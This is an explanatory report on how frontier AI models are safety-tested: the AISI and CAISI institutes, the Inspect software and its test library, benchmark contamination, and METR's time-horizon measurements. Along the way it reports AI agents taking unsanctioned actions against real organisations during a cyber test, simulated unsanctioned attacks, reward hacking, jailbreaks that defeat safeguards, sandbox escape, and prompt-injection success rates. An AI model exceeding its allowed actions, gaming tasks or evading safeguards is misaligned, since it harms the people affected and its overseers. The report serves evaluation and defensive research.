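# Shared infrastructure and methods for measuring the safety of frontier AI

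## What frontier AI evaluations are and who runs them

Frontier AI evaluations are structured tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers, governments and independent research groups run them to learn what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards work. Much of the work concerns severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or AI systems acting outside human control. The field is young, and the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), was set up only in November 2023. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, said the science was too immature for an outside test to certify a model as safe. Companies and governments still use the results when they decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards.

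### Basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI model or system, run to support or refute a stated claim about it. A driving test, for example, tests the claim that a candidate can drive safely alone, and the examiner picks manoeuvres relevant to that claim. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models, like a written theory test that every candidate takes under the same marking scheme. Evaluators often include benchmarks in evaluations, but a benchmark score supports a claim about danger only if someone has argued that the tasks represent the dangerous activity.

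A language model alone only takes in text and produces text. To work on a computer, it needs a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which it acts during a test. Some writers call this a scaffold. A model that acts through a harness over many steps is an agent. A faulty harness can make a capable model do badly on a test.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can before scoring it. AISI's methods include rewording prompts, changing settings such as the randomness of the output, training the model further, bypassing its safeguards and building it a better harness. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Elicitation can also make a model look stronger than it is if evaluators tune their set-up on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing.

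A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. Sandboxes can fail. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### Capability, propensity, safeguards and uplift

Capability tests measure whether a model can do something. A common format in computer security is "capture the flag", in which an agent has to find text (the "flag") hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is automatic because the agent either returns the flag or does not. For written answers, AISI uses other language models as graders, gives them marking guides written by subject experts, and calibrates them against human experts' scores. Such tests require few enough resources to cover many subjects. But they do not resemble the way people use a model,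 and AISI advises against making strong claims based on them alone.

A model's propensity to take an action is different from its ability to take it. A model that can tamper with a widely used software package might never do so unasked, or might do so whenever it helps finish a task. Evaluators therefore give the model an opportunity to take the bad action and count how often it does. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this sort in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such a frequency depends on the situations the testers chose, so it is safer to use for ranking models than for predicting what one of them will do in an office or a bank.

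Safeguard tests check whether attackers can get past a model's protections, which are its training to refuse harmful requests, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring of its use. Evaluators play the attacker, a practice called red teaming. In February 2026, AISI described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks (inputs that defeat the protections across many different requests) against the best-defended systems. A successful attack proves that the protections can be defeated, while a failed one is weaker evidence that they work, because another attacker may have more time or a better idea.

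Human uplift studies measure how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. Researchers give one group the model and another group existing tools, such as internet search, and set both the same task. For example, if 20 of 50 people finished with search alone and 30 of 50 finished with the model, the uplift would be 20 percentage points. For misuse, these studies come closest to measuring what a government wants to know, though the tasks have to be harmless stand-ins for the real ones. The studies are slow and need careful design. AISI uses them partly to learn what level of capability should cause concern, and then tracks that level with cheaper automated tests.

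Time pressure pushes evaluators towards quicker tests. Under the tiers that AISI was piloting in 2024, automated tests took a few days, and worrying or surprising results led to one or two weeks of manual elicitation and some red teaming. Full red teaming, perhaps with an uplift study, could take several more weeks. The scheme relies on the quick tests not missing dangers that the slower ones would catch, an assumption AISI listed as an open question.

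### The main organisations

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. It tests models before and after release, and it wrote Inspect, a free software framework that many evaluators now use to build their tests.

Its American counterpart has had three names. The Commerce Department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of the agreements and evaluations that people cite use the name CAISI.

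The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes and offices that compare methods and run joint exercises. The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

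The most important research groups in this field outside government are METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI. METR, in Berkeley, started in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and took its current name in December 2023 as an independent non-profit. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, studies whether models deceive their developers or pursue hidden aims. Epoch AI, founded in 2022, tracks trends in AI and runs benchmarks, including the mathematics test FrontierMath.

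Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. It publishes descriptions of its members' safety practices. These are a useful record of what members do or are considering, but they come from the companies whose models are being tested.

### From a test result to a decision

An evaluation result matters to safety when someone has agreed beforehand to act on it. Developers make these commitments in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of measured or expected ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

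The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual process in two stages. First, the developer tests whether the model reaches a threshold, such as giving substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so evaluators use a risk model, an account of the steps by which a person could use a chatbot to make a weapon. They test the steps that experts think hold people back, such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. If the model stays below the threshold, this risk doesn't prevent further training or release. If it crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer delays further training or release.

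Several steps in this process depend on judgement. The laboratory questions may measure general knowledge of microbiology more than the ability to build anything. A model may score just below a threshold because its testers stopped elicitation too early. AISI wants evaluators to define in advance which results count as crossing a threshold, which would at least stop a developer from reinterpreting an unwelcome score. Outside assessors can also help by repeating the developer's tests, criticising their design or attacking the model with their own methods. The Forum considers repetition especially useful when a result is close to a threshold.

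### What governments ask for

In the European Union, the main text is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risk, signatories agree to run evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. An evaluation is internally valid if its result holds for the test itself and does not come from a fault in the method, such as a broken scorer or answers that leaked into the training data. It is externally valid if the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. It is reproducible if other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

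A test can have one of these qualities and lack another. For example, a flawless, repeatable capture-the-flag exercise may still reveal little about attacks on a defended company network. CAISI, a US government body, has drafted similar guidelines on the validity, transparency and reproducibility of automated evaluations, with public comment open until the end of March 2026 (NIST, 2026).

US government testing before release is formally voluntary. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions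 with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do.

Four weeks later President Trump gave the leading role to other agencies in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* points out that CAISI's parent, NIST, has only a consulting role. Under the order, several agencies are to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. That is enough time for automated tests and some red teaming, but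 an uplift study could use up most of it. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

In practice, the arrangement has looked less voluntary. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that by late June the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both call the result a de facto licensing system. The June episodes show that the government can hold a model back, but they are weaker evidence that a test score determines whether it does, because both came before the testing framework was complete.

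The administration finalised that framework in August but had not released it a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The NSA plays a leading part in the programme, but its deputy director would not say which companies had joined, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The White House later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot check which models the framework covers. Conner adds that the framework may bar developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which would matter a lot to AISI.

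CAISI is in a weak position. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### Why the work needs lasting infrastructure

An evaluation goes out of date quickly. Between spring and late September 2026, AISI reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. A released model may also need retesting if its developer connects it to new tools, or if someone else publishes a better harness that brings out abilities the first testers never saw. A team that wrote its software and tasks from scratch each time would spend the few weeks before a release building them instead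 of testing the model.

The other reason is that results need to be comparable. If a model solves a task in 30% of independent attempts, a laboratory that allows one attempt will record a success rate of 30%. A laboratory that allows ten, and counts the task as solved if any attempt works, will record 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who didn't know the rules would think they described two very different models. Limits on computing power can also mislead. AISI found that raising them changed both the measured capability of agents and the apparent speed of progress. The Frontier Model Forum says that results from different assessors are hard to compare because technical standards are lacking. To tell whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's, evaluators need to run both on the same tasks under the same rules, so somebody has to maintain the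 tasks, code and records for years.

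## The shared software and test libraries

Researchers were sharing test software before governments set up institutes to use it. EleutherAI, a research collective, released its Language Model Evaluation Harness in 2021 so that anyone could run many benchmarks with the same code. In 2022 Stanford University published HELM, which tested 30 language models under the same conditions, and more than 400 researchers contributed tasks to another collection, BIG-bench.

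Those projects mainly scored text. Testing an agent also requires tools, a sandbox and limits on how long the agent may work, and organisations tended to write the code for these themselves. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, JJ Allaire blamed these separate efforts for duplicated work and a lack of peer review. Allaire created Inspect, which AISI released as open-source software in May 2024.

### One agent task in Inspect

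The documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* includes a short capture-the-flag task that shows how the parts fit together. The task starts with a dataset, a table whose records each have an input (the prompt for the model) and a target (the right answer, or guidance for grading). In this task, the input describes a hacking challenge and the target is the flag. Each record also supplies files that Inspect copies into the sandbox, so every model starts with the same material. In multiple-choice tests, authors can shuffle the options using a fixed random seed, so a second team using the same seed will get the same order.

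The solver produces the answer. In a simple quiz, it sends the question to the model once. The hacking task uses a built-in agent called react, which runs the model in a loop. The model reasons about what to do, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps until it submits an answer. It has one tool for shell commands and another for Python code. It may submit up to three answers, and the run stops after 30 messages. Task authors can also limit time, cost and tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). All these limits are in the task's code, so another team can copy them.

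When the model asks to run a command, Inspect sends the command to the sandbox, in this case a Docker container. A container is a packaged computing environment that another team can rebuild from the same instructions. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect and its connection to the model stay outside the container. An agent would therefore have to break out of the container to reach the code that scores it. AISI is already considering how future agents might try to break out.

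The scorer in this example checks whether the flag appears anywhere in the submitted answer. This takes little compute and requires no judgment, but it would also pass an answer containing fifty guesses if one were right. When a language model grades free-text answers, Inspect by default uses the model being tested as the grader. A team that wants an independent grader has to choose one, and anyone repeating the run has to use the same one.

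Finally, Inspect writes a log of the run. According to UK AISI's *Log Viewer*, the log includes details of the dataset, solver and scorer, along with the git revision, which identifies the exact version of the code. Inspect can also use the log to restart a failed run. UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* describes a command that takes the code, model connection, sandbox and other settings from the log.

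Even so, a second team may not get the same score. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, and companies withdraw old models. When METR updated its tests in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer public (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

### The five layers of the Engineering Playbook

In June 2026, UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to Inspect and the other systems it needs, with links to the code that is open. According to *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, this supporting work is rarely documented, and every team that attempts serious evaluation rebuilds it. The Playbook divides the work into five layers, and a team can adopt any of them separately.

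The first layer, Evaluate, is Inspect, which helps testers compare models from different companies even though each company has its own way of receiving requests. It supports more than 20 model providers, so a tester can run the same task on another company's model by changing one setting.

Isolate deals with the danger of running commands that an agent has written. UK AISI released the tools for this in August 2025. A Docker plugin handles ordinary agent tests, and a Kubernetes plugin simulates larger environments, starting and stopping containers as demand changes. For high-risk tests, a Proxmox plugin provides virtual machines, which separate the agent more strongly from the host computer. In its guidance, AISI asks testers to consider three kinds of isolation: which tools the agent has, whether it could compromise the host, and what it can reach over a network. These can vary independently.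 For example, an agent that summarises web pages needs internet access but doesn't need to run code. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of containers.

Connect is a software layer between researchers and the companies whose models they call. It controls spending and keeps a record that the organisation can audit. Without it, an institute with many researchers would struggle to track who had sent what to which company, and how much it had cost.

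Run is a platform that gives researchers a machine, data, computing power and a way to turn finished tools into applications that colleagues can use. Scale lets an institute use a supercomputer to host and study the largest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download but few can run.

METR has built a similar open platform for itself, *Inspect Hawk*, which runs Inspect on Amazon's cloud. A researcher lists tasks, agents and models in one file, and Hawk runs every combination, manages access to the models and stores the results in a database. It also controls who may run each model or read its logs, which is useful for a group that tests unreleased models. Hawk does much of what Isolate, Connect and Run do, so AISI and METR now both use Inspect but have each built their own platform around it.

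### Why Apollo and METR switched

Apollo Research had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework when it began a three-month trial of Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists the gains and losses Apollo expected. A common framework would save each group from solving the same problems, such as building secure sandboxes. It would also make tests and expertise easier to share, because Apollo had found it painful to rewrite its evaluations for partners who used other software.

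By switching to Inspect, Apollo would lose control over basic design decisions. Its own framework put more emphasis on type safety, which catches certain programming mistakes before the code runs. Inspect was also more general than Apollo needed, which could make it harder to debug, and new features might take longer to arrive. Moving the existing tests could take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

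The trial changed Apollo's mind about the effort involved in adopting Inspect. Inspect handled Apollo's existing tests at scale, and Apollo expected it to gain features that would have taken its own staff months to build. Apollo also trusted the developers, who often answered hard questions within hours and sometimes added a feature overnight. Such support is a good reason to adopt software, but it depends on AISI continuing to employ or fund responsive developers. Apollo expected them to maintain Inspect for "at least a few years".

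METR built its framework, Vivaria, in 2023. On its *Vivaria* page, METR now recommends Inspect for new projects and says it is winding down work on new Vivaria features. By January 2026, METR had moved its best-known measurements to Inspect, which changed the estimates only slightly.

Outside programmers also contribute to Inspect. Allaire counted more than 50 contributors when AISI announced Inspect Evals in 2024, and UK AISI counted more than 240 by June 2026. Those figures show wide interest, but they don't measure how many people understand the core code well enough to spot a serious mistake in it.

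### Keeping a library of 200 tests working

Inspect Evals is a separate project, a library of ready-made tests that run on Inspect. AISI, the Vector Institute in Canada and the British non-profit Arcadia Impact created it. By May 2026, it had more than 120 evaluations containing over 200 Inspect tasks, according to its *About the Register*.

Most of these tests began as code academics had written for a single paper. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the library's maintainers brought such code up to standard. Volunteers worked in groups of five to ten for five weeks under a project manager. Each volunteer wrote a plan, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed, and then rewrote the test for Inspect. Pairs of volunteers checked each other's work, and someone also read the logs to make sure a leading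 model or a human could complete the tasks.

The last step was to run a leading model and compare its score with the one in the original paper. The maintainers wanted the two scores to agree within 5% and investigated when they did not. Disagreements were fairly common because the original papers often left out details such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

This check is weaker than it looks because volunteers could not always afford a full run. In those cases, they tested a random sample of 10–20% of the questions or spent up to $100. Suppose the published score is 50%, the volunteer tests 100 questions, and the allowed gap is five percentage points. Even a perfect new version will fail by chance about 27% of the time, and a version with a bug that lowers the model's true score to 45% will pass about half the time. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that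 small samples add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

Tests also change after they enter the library. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* asks contributors to give a task a new version number if a change could affect its results or the way people run it. *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*, also from Inspect Evals, uses the example of MLE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions. In February 2026, version 3-A dropped a competition that was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised a time limit to six minutes and let users choose how much processing power and memory to provide. Scores from the two versions may not be comparable, so a report should give the version as well as the test's name.

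Keeping every test in one package became too difficult because two tests might need incompatible versions of the same supporting software, and checking each new test thoroughly took too long. On 8 May 2026, the library stopped accepting code for new tests and became a register. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to one exact version.

Inspect Evals automatically checks each submission, for example to confirm that the repository is public and the version exists. Anthropic's Claude then reviews the code to check that the task appears runnable, the description is accurate, and the code does nothing malicious, such as stealing a user's passwords. A human maintainer can overrule Claude's objections. The library's older standards for validity and scoring are now advisory, so a listing in the register is much weaker evidence of quality than inclusion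 in the old library was.

The maintainers had limited money for a project that governments relied on. AISI paid for development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, supported the volunteer programme. In autumn 2025, the maintainers asked AISI for enough money to employ the equivalent of three full-time people, up from 1.5. They ended up with funding for 1.2, according to their appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. Donors there gave the $50,000 needed to cover the gap. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, thought a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions.

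The appeal also reported complaints from users, including six staff at AISI and two at CAISI. Some didn't trust the tests and rechecked them themselves. Tests crashed, or kept running with badly configured tools without warning. Other tests missed reward hacking, in which a model uses a shortcut to get credit without doing what the task was meant to test. These faults are serious because governments use the software around the release of a model.

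Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the Inspect Evals library. As of *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, the library accepts changes only from approved contributors. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload logs that show it.

### Broken questions and leaked answers

Well-written code doesn't make a test reliable if its questions contain errors. The best-known example is MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark from 2020 that covers subjects from history to genetics. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), so a model that hasn't seen the answer key can't score much above 93%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% in 2024, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% a year later. That 1.5-point gain is less than a quarter of the share of faulty questions. A score of 98% would be suspicious, because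 the most likely way for a model to match a wrong answer key is to have seen it.

Agent tasks have more parts that can break. In its January 2026 update, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, together almost a third of the set. The reasons were usually confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to reward-hack. An impossible task makes a dangerous model look safer than it is, and a task with a shortcut makes a weak model look capable.

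Some of this checking can use the same software as the tests. *BenchMarker* (2026), a tool built on Inspect, looks for flaws in multiple-choice questions. It passes the questions themselves to scorers, which check for badly written items, shortcuts to the answer and signs of contamination.

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers are in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. A model can then score well without having the ability being tested, like a student who has seen the exam paper. If someone has posted the solutions to a test online, an agent with web search may find them while taking it. Shared libraries add to the problem because they make tests easy to download, so a developer can collect them as training data, perhaps by accident.

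One remedy is to keep the test private. Abbas and colleagues found that this works badly for a shared library, because each group restricts access in its own way and the maintainers had trouble getting results on private test sets. They wanted one trusted procedure for everyone. A private test also can't be kept fully secret from a company that runs the model on its own computers, because the tester has to send it the questions.

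Another remedy is to write new questions after the model's training ends. That deals with past leaks, at least for questions that don't closely resemble old ones, but it is expensive and makes results harder to compare from year to year. If this year's questions are slightly easier than last year's, the models will appear to have improved. Running some older models on the new questions helps to separate real improvement from easier questions, provided those models are still available.

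NIST is trying a third approach, in which a neutral body holds the data and tests developers' models on it. NIST (2026) set out the plan for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 24 July. Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes each model's scores with a measure of uncertainty. Blind testing prevents developers from training on the questions and scores every model by the same rules.

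AITE began with results from a single model on three tests, which cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. None of these tests measures a severe danger from frontier AI, so the programme is relevant to safety because of its method. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones. It plans to expand the programme in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks.

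Blind testing also makes broken questions harder to find. Outsiders could find MMLU's errors because they had access to its questions. With a closed dataset, only NIST and the data provider can read the questions, so they need to check them unusually well. Publishing old questions whenever new ones replace them would partly solve this, although outsiders would then find the errors only after the scores had been used.

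### Does a common framework spread common errors?

Abbas and colleagues, who maintain Inspect Evals, raised this objection themselves. They warned of "evaluation monocultures", in which everyone uses the same tests and misses the same abilities, and said that a mistake in a popular library could spread to everyone who used it. This worry is realistic. An AISI employee quoted in the Manifund appeal pointed out that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the one in Inspect Evals. If the British and American institutes got similar results, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed, because both versions could contain the same bug.

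Shared components have already caused trouble. Many of the library's tests load their data with software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When that software moved to version 4.0.0, some tests stopped working. The maintainers warned that such updates can also change how a test behaves without anyone noticing, which is worse than an obvious failure.

The reply is that open code makes mistakes easier to find. A bug in a private framework may go unnoticed for years because only a few employees read the code. Hundreds of people use the same parts of Inspect, and a fix reaches all of them. An AISI engineer quoted in the same appeal said that bug reports from Inspect Evals users had helped guide the development of Inspect.

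That works well for mistakes in code that people can run today, but less well for results that are already published. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, tried to reconstruct earlier published claims for 124 evaluations in a fixed copy of Inspect Evals, and had enough evidence for only 14. In 47 of the other 110, nothing firmly linked the claim to the records behind it. Another 35 lacked the observations needed to compare systems, and nine lacked a record of the grading model's decisions. The tests may still run, but a new run produces new answers and cannot show whether a bug affected the old ones.

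Qin and Tong also show that the ranking of models can depend on the scoring rule. AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions can trick an agent into doing something its user didn't ask for. Under the published method, attacks succeeded about 21% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and about 27% against GPT-4o-mini, so Gemini looked safer. Another documented method, which differs in which runs it counts, gave 32% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-4o-mini, reversing their order. Claude 3.5 was the safest by far under both. Qin and Tong regard the second method as disputed and leave it out of their main analysis. But if every laboratory used the same scorer, they would all report the same order, and nobody would have much reason to check whether another method changed it.

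The missing records are the easier problem to fix. Evaluators can publish their logs with their scores, after removing anything dangerous or confidential. If someone later finds a faulty scorer, they can correct it and rescore the model's original answers without paying to run the model again. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format for results that includes the context needed to interpret a score, tools for converting existing results, and a public collection of results.

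Logs are less help when everyone has made the same choice and nobody thinks to question it. A second framework can reveal such choices. METR ran the same tasks in Vivaria and Inspect and discovered that two of five models did significantly better in Vivaria. As groups retire their own software, few will be able to make such comparisons. For the results that matter most, such as a score just below a capability threshold, it would be worth paying a second team to rebuild the test from its written description, without the shared code.

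## Measuring AI by how long tasks take human experts

METR has measured AI models' time horizons since March 2025, through a change of software, several changes of tasks and a correction to its statistics. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. If a model's 50% horizon is two hours, METR expects it to complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may finish much sooner, because agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they can do.

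METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. The chart has been unusually influential for a benchmark. A Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* credited it with introducing many people to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian think the chart helped build support for slowing AI development (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026).

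*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose time as its measure because agents seemed to have most of the knowledge they needed for single steps but struggled to string many steps together. A longer task usually has more steps, so its length should predict whether an agent fails. Hours are also easier to understand than a score of 63% on a test that few readers have seen.

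### Timing people and running models

The tasks come from three collections. One has 66 very short software tasks, some of which take a person a few seconds. HCAST supplies 157 longer tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and RE-Bench adds five research tasks, such as making machine-learning code run faster. A program scores the answers.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the time each task takes human experts. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. About four people attempt a typical task. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes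 four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

METR has no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. The people it hires also start without knowledge of the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who had worked on the same code for years would often be faster.

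METR first runs a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness and fix faults. It then launches six independent runs of every task in a separate, larger set. Each run passes or fails. Staff check that the model had enough tokens to finish, and they use language models, keyword searches and their own reading to look for reward hacking in the records. Several people review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score, a step that lowered METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

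### From pass rates to a horizon

METR now has a success rate for every task and a human time for every task. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. The formula is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the 50% horizon. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The slope β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

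The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate q:

t = h × 2^(−ln(q / (1 − q)) / β)

Suppose a model's 50% horizon is 240 minutes and its log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling. For 80% success, q / (1 − q) is 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 240 / 2^2.31, or about 48 minutes. The model that manages half of all four-hour tasks therefore reaches 80% only on tasks a fifth as long. On eight-hour tasks, the curve predicts that it will succeed 35% of the time. (METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula with natural logarithms throughout, which changes the units of β but not the answers.)

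The formula would also give a 99% horizon of just over one minute. METR doesn't report such figures because it has far too few tasks to check them. One of the original paper's main authors estimated in a later METR note on its limitations that each band of task lengths would need about 300 very different tasks. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%, because if 2% were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99%.

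METR makes two adjustments because some tasks resemble each other. It sorts the tasks into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly draws families, tasks and runs at random from its data and refits the curve to each sample. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note on limitations says its author had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half.

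A model with a 50% success rate may also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying after a failure would therefore help less than if every task had a 50% chance of success.

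### Versions of the measurement

Kwa and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks in the original version. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leader at the time, had reached nearly an hour.

By January 2026, the best models could do most of the tasks, so METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had been timed with people doing them, compared with six of the 14 in the old set. The other lengths were estimates.

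The extra tasks made the results more precise. For Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The tasks also changed the measured trend in AI progress. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, to less than four minutes. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them.

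On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, a penalty for steep slopes that had made every curve a little too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a curve that is too flat drops to 50% at a longer task length and overstates the model's time horizon. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

Two days later Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, described the measurement as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An interval that wide makes it very hard to tell leading models apart, but even its lower end was above Opus 4.5's central estimate from a few months earlier. In January Cotra had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026, and now considered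 that much too low.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. None of METR's tasks took longer than 30 hours. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

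METR then had to judge new models by other means. In September it examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and considered it a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) based this judgment mainly on one task about training a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. Such evidence can show that a model has improved, but it doesn't give a number to plot on a chart going back to 2019.

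On 20 November 2026 METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks, known as TH2, and described a further statistical model, MCI, in an appendix. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. In January METR had found doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so the new figure does not indicate further acceleration.

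Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because measuring them takes a lot of skilled work and time. If four people each spend 40 hours on a task, METR needs 160 hours of skilled work to measure the length of that one task. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year, so tasks that were too hard for AI models when METR commissioned them may be easy by the time it has finished timing them.

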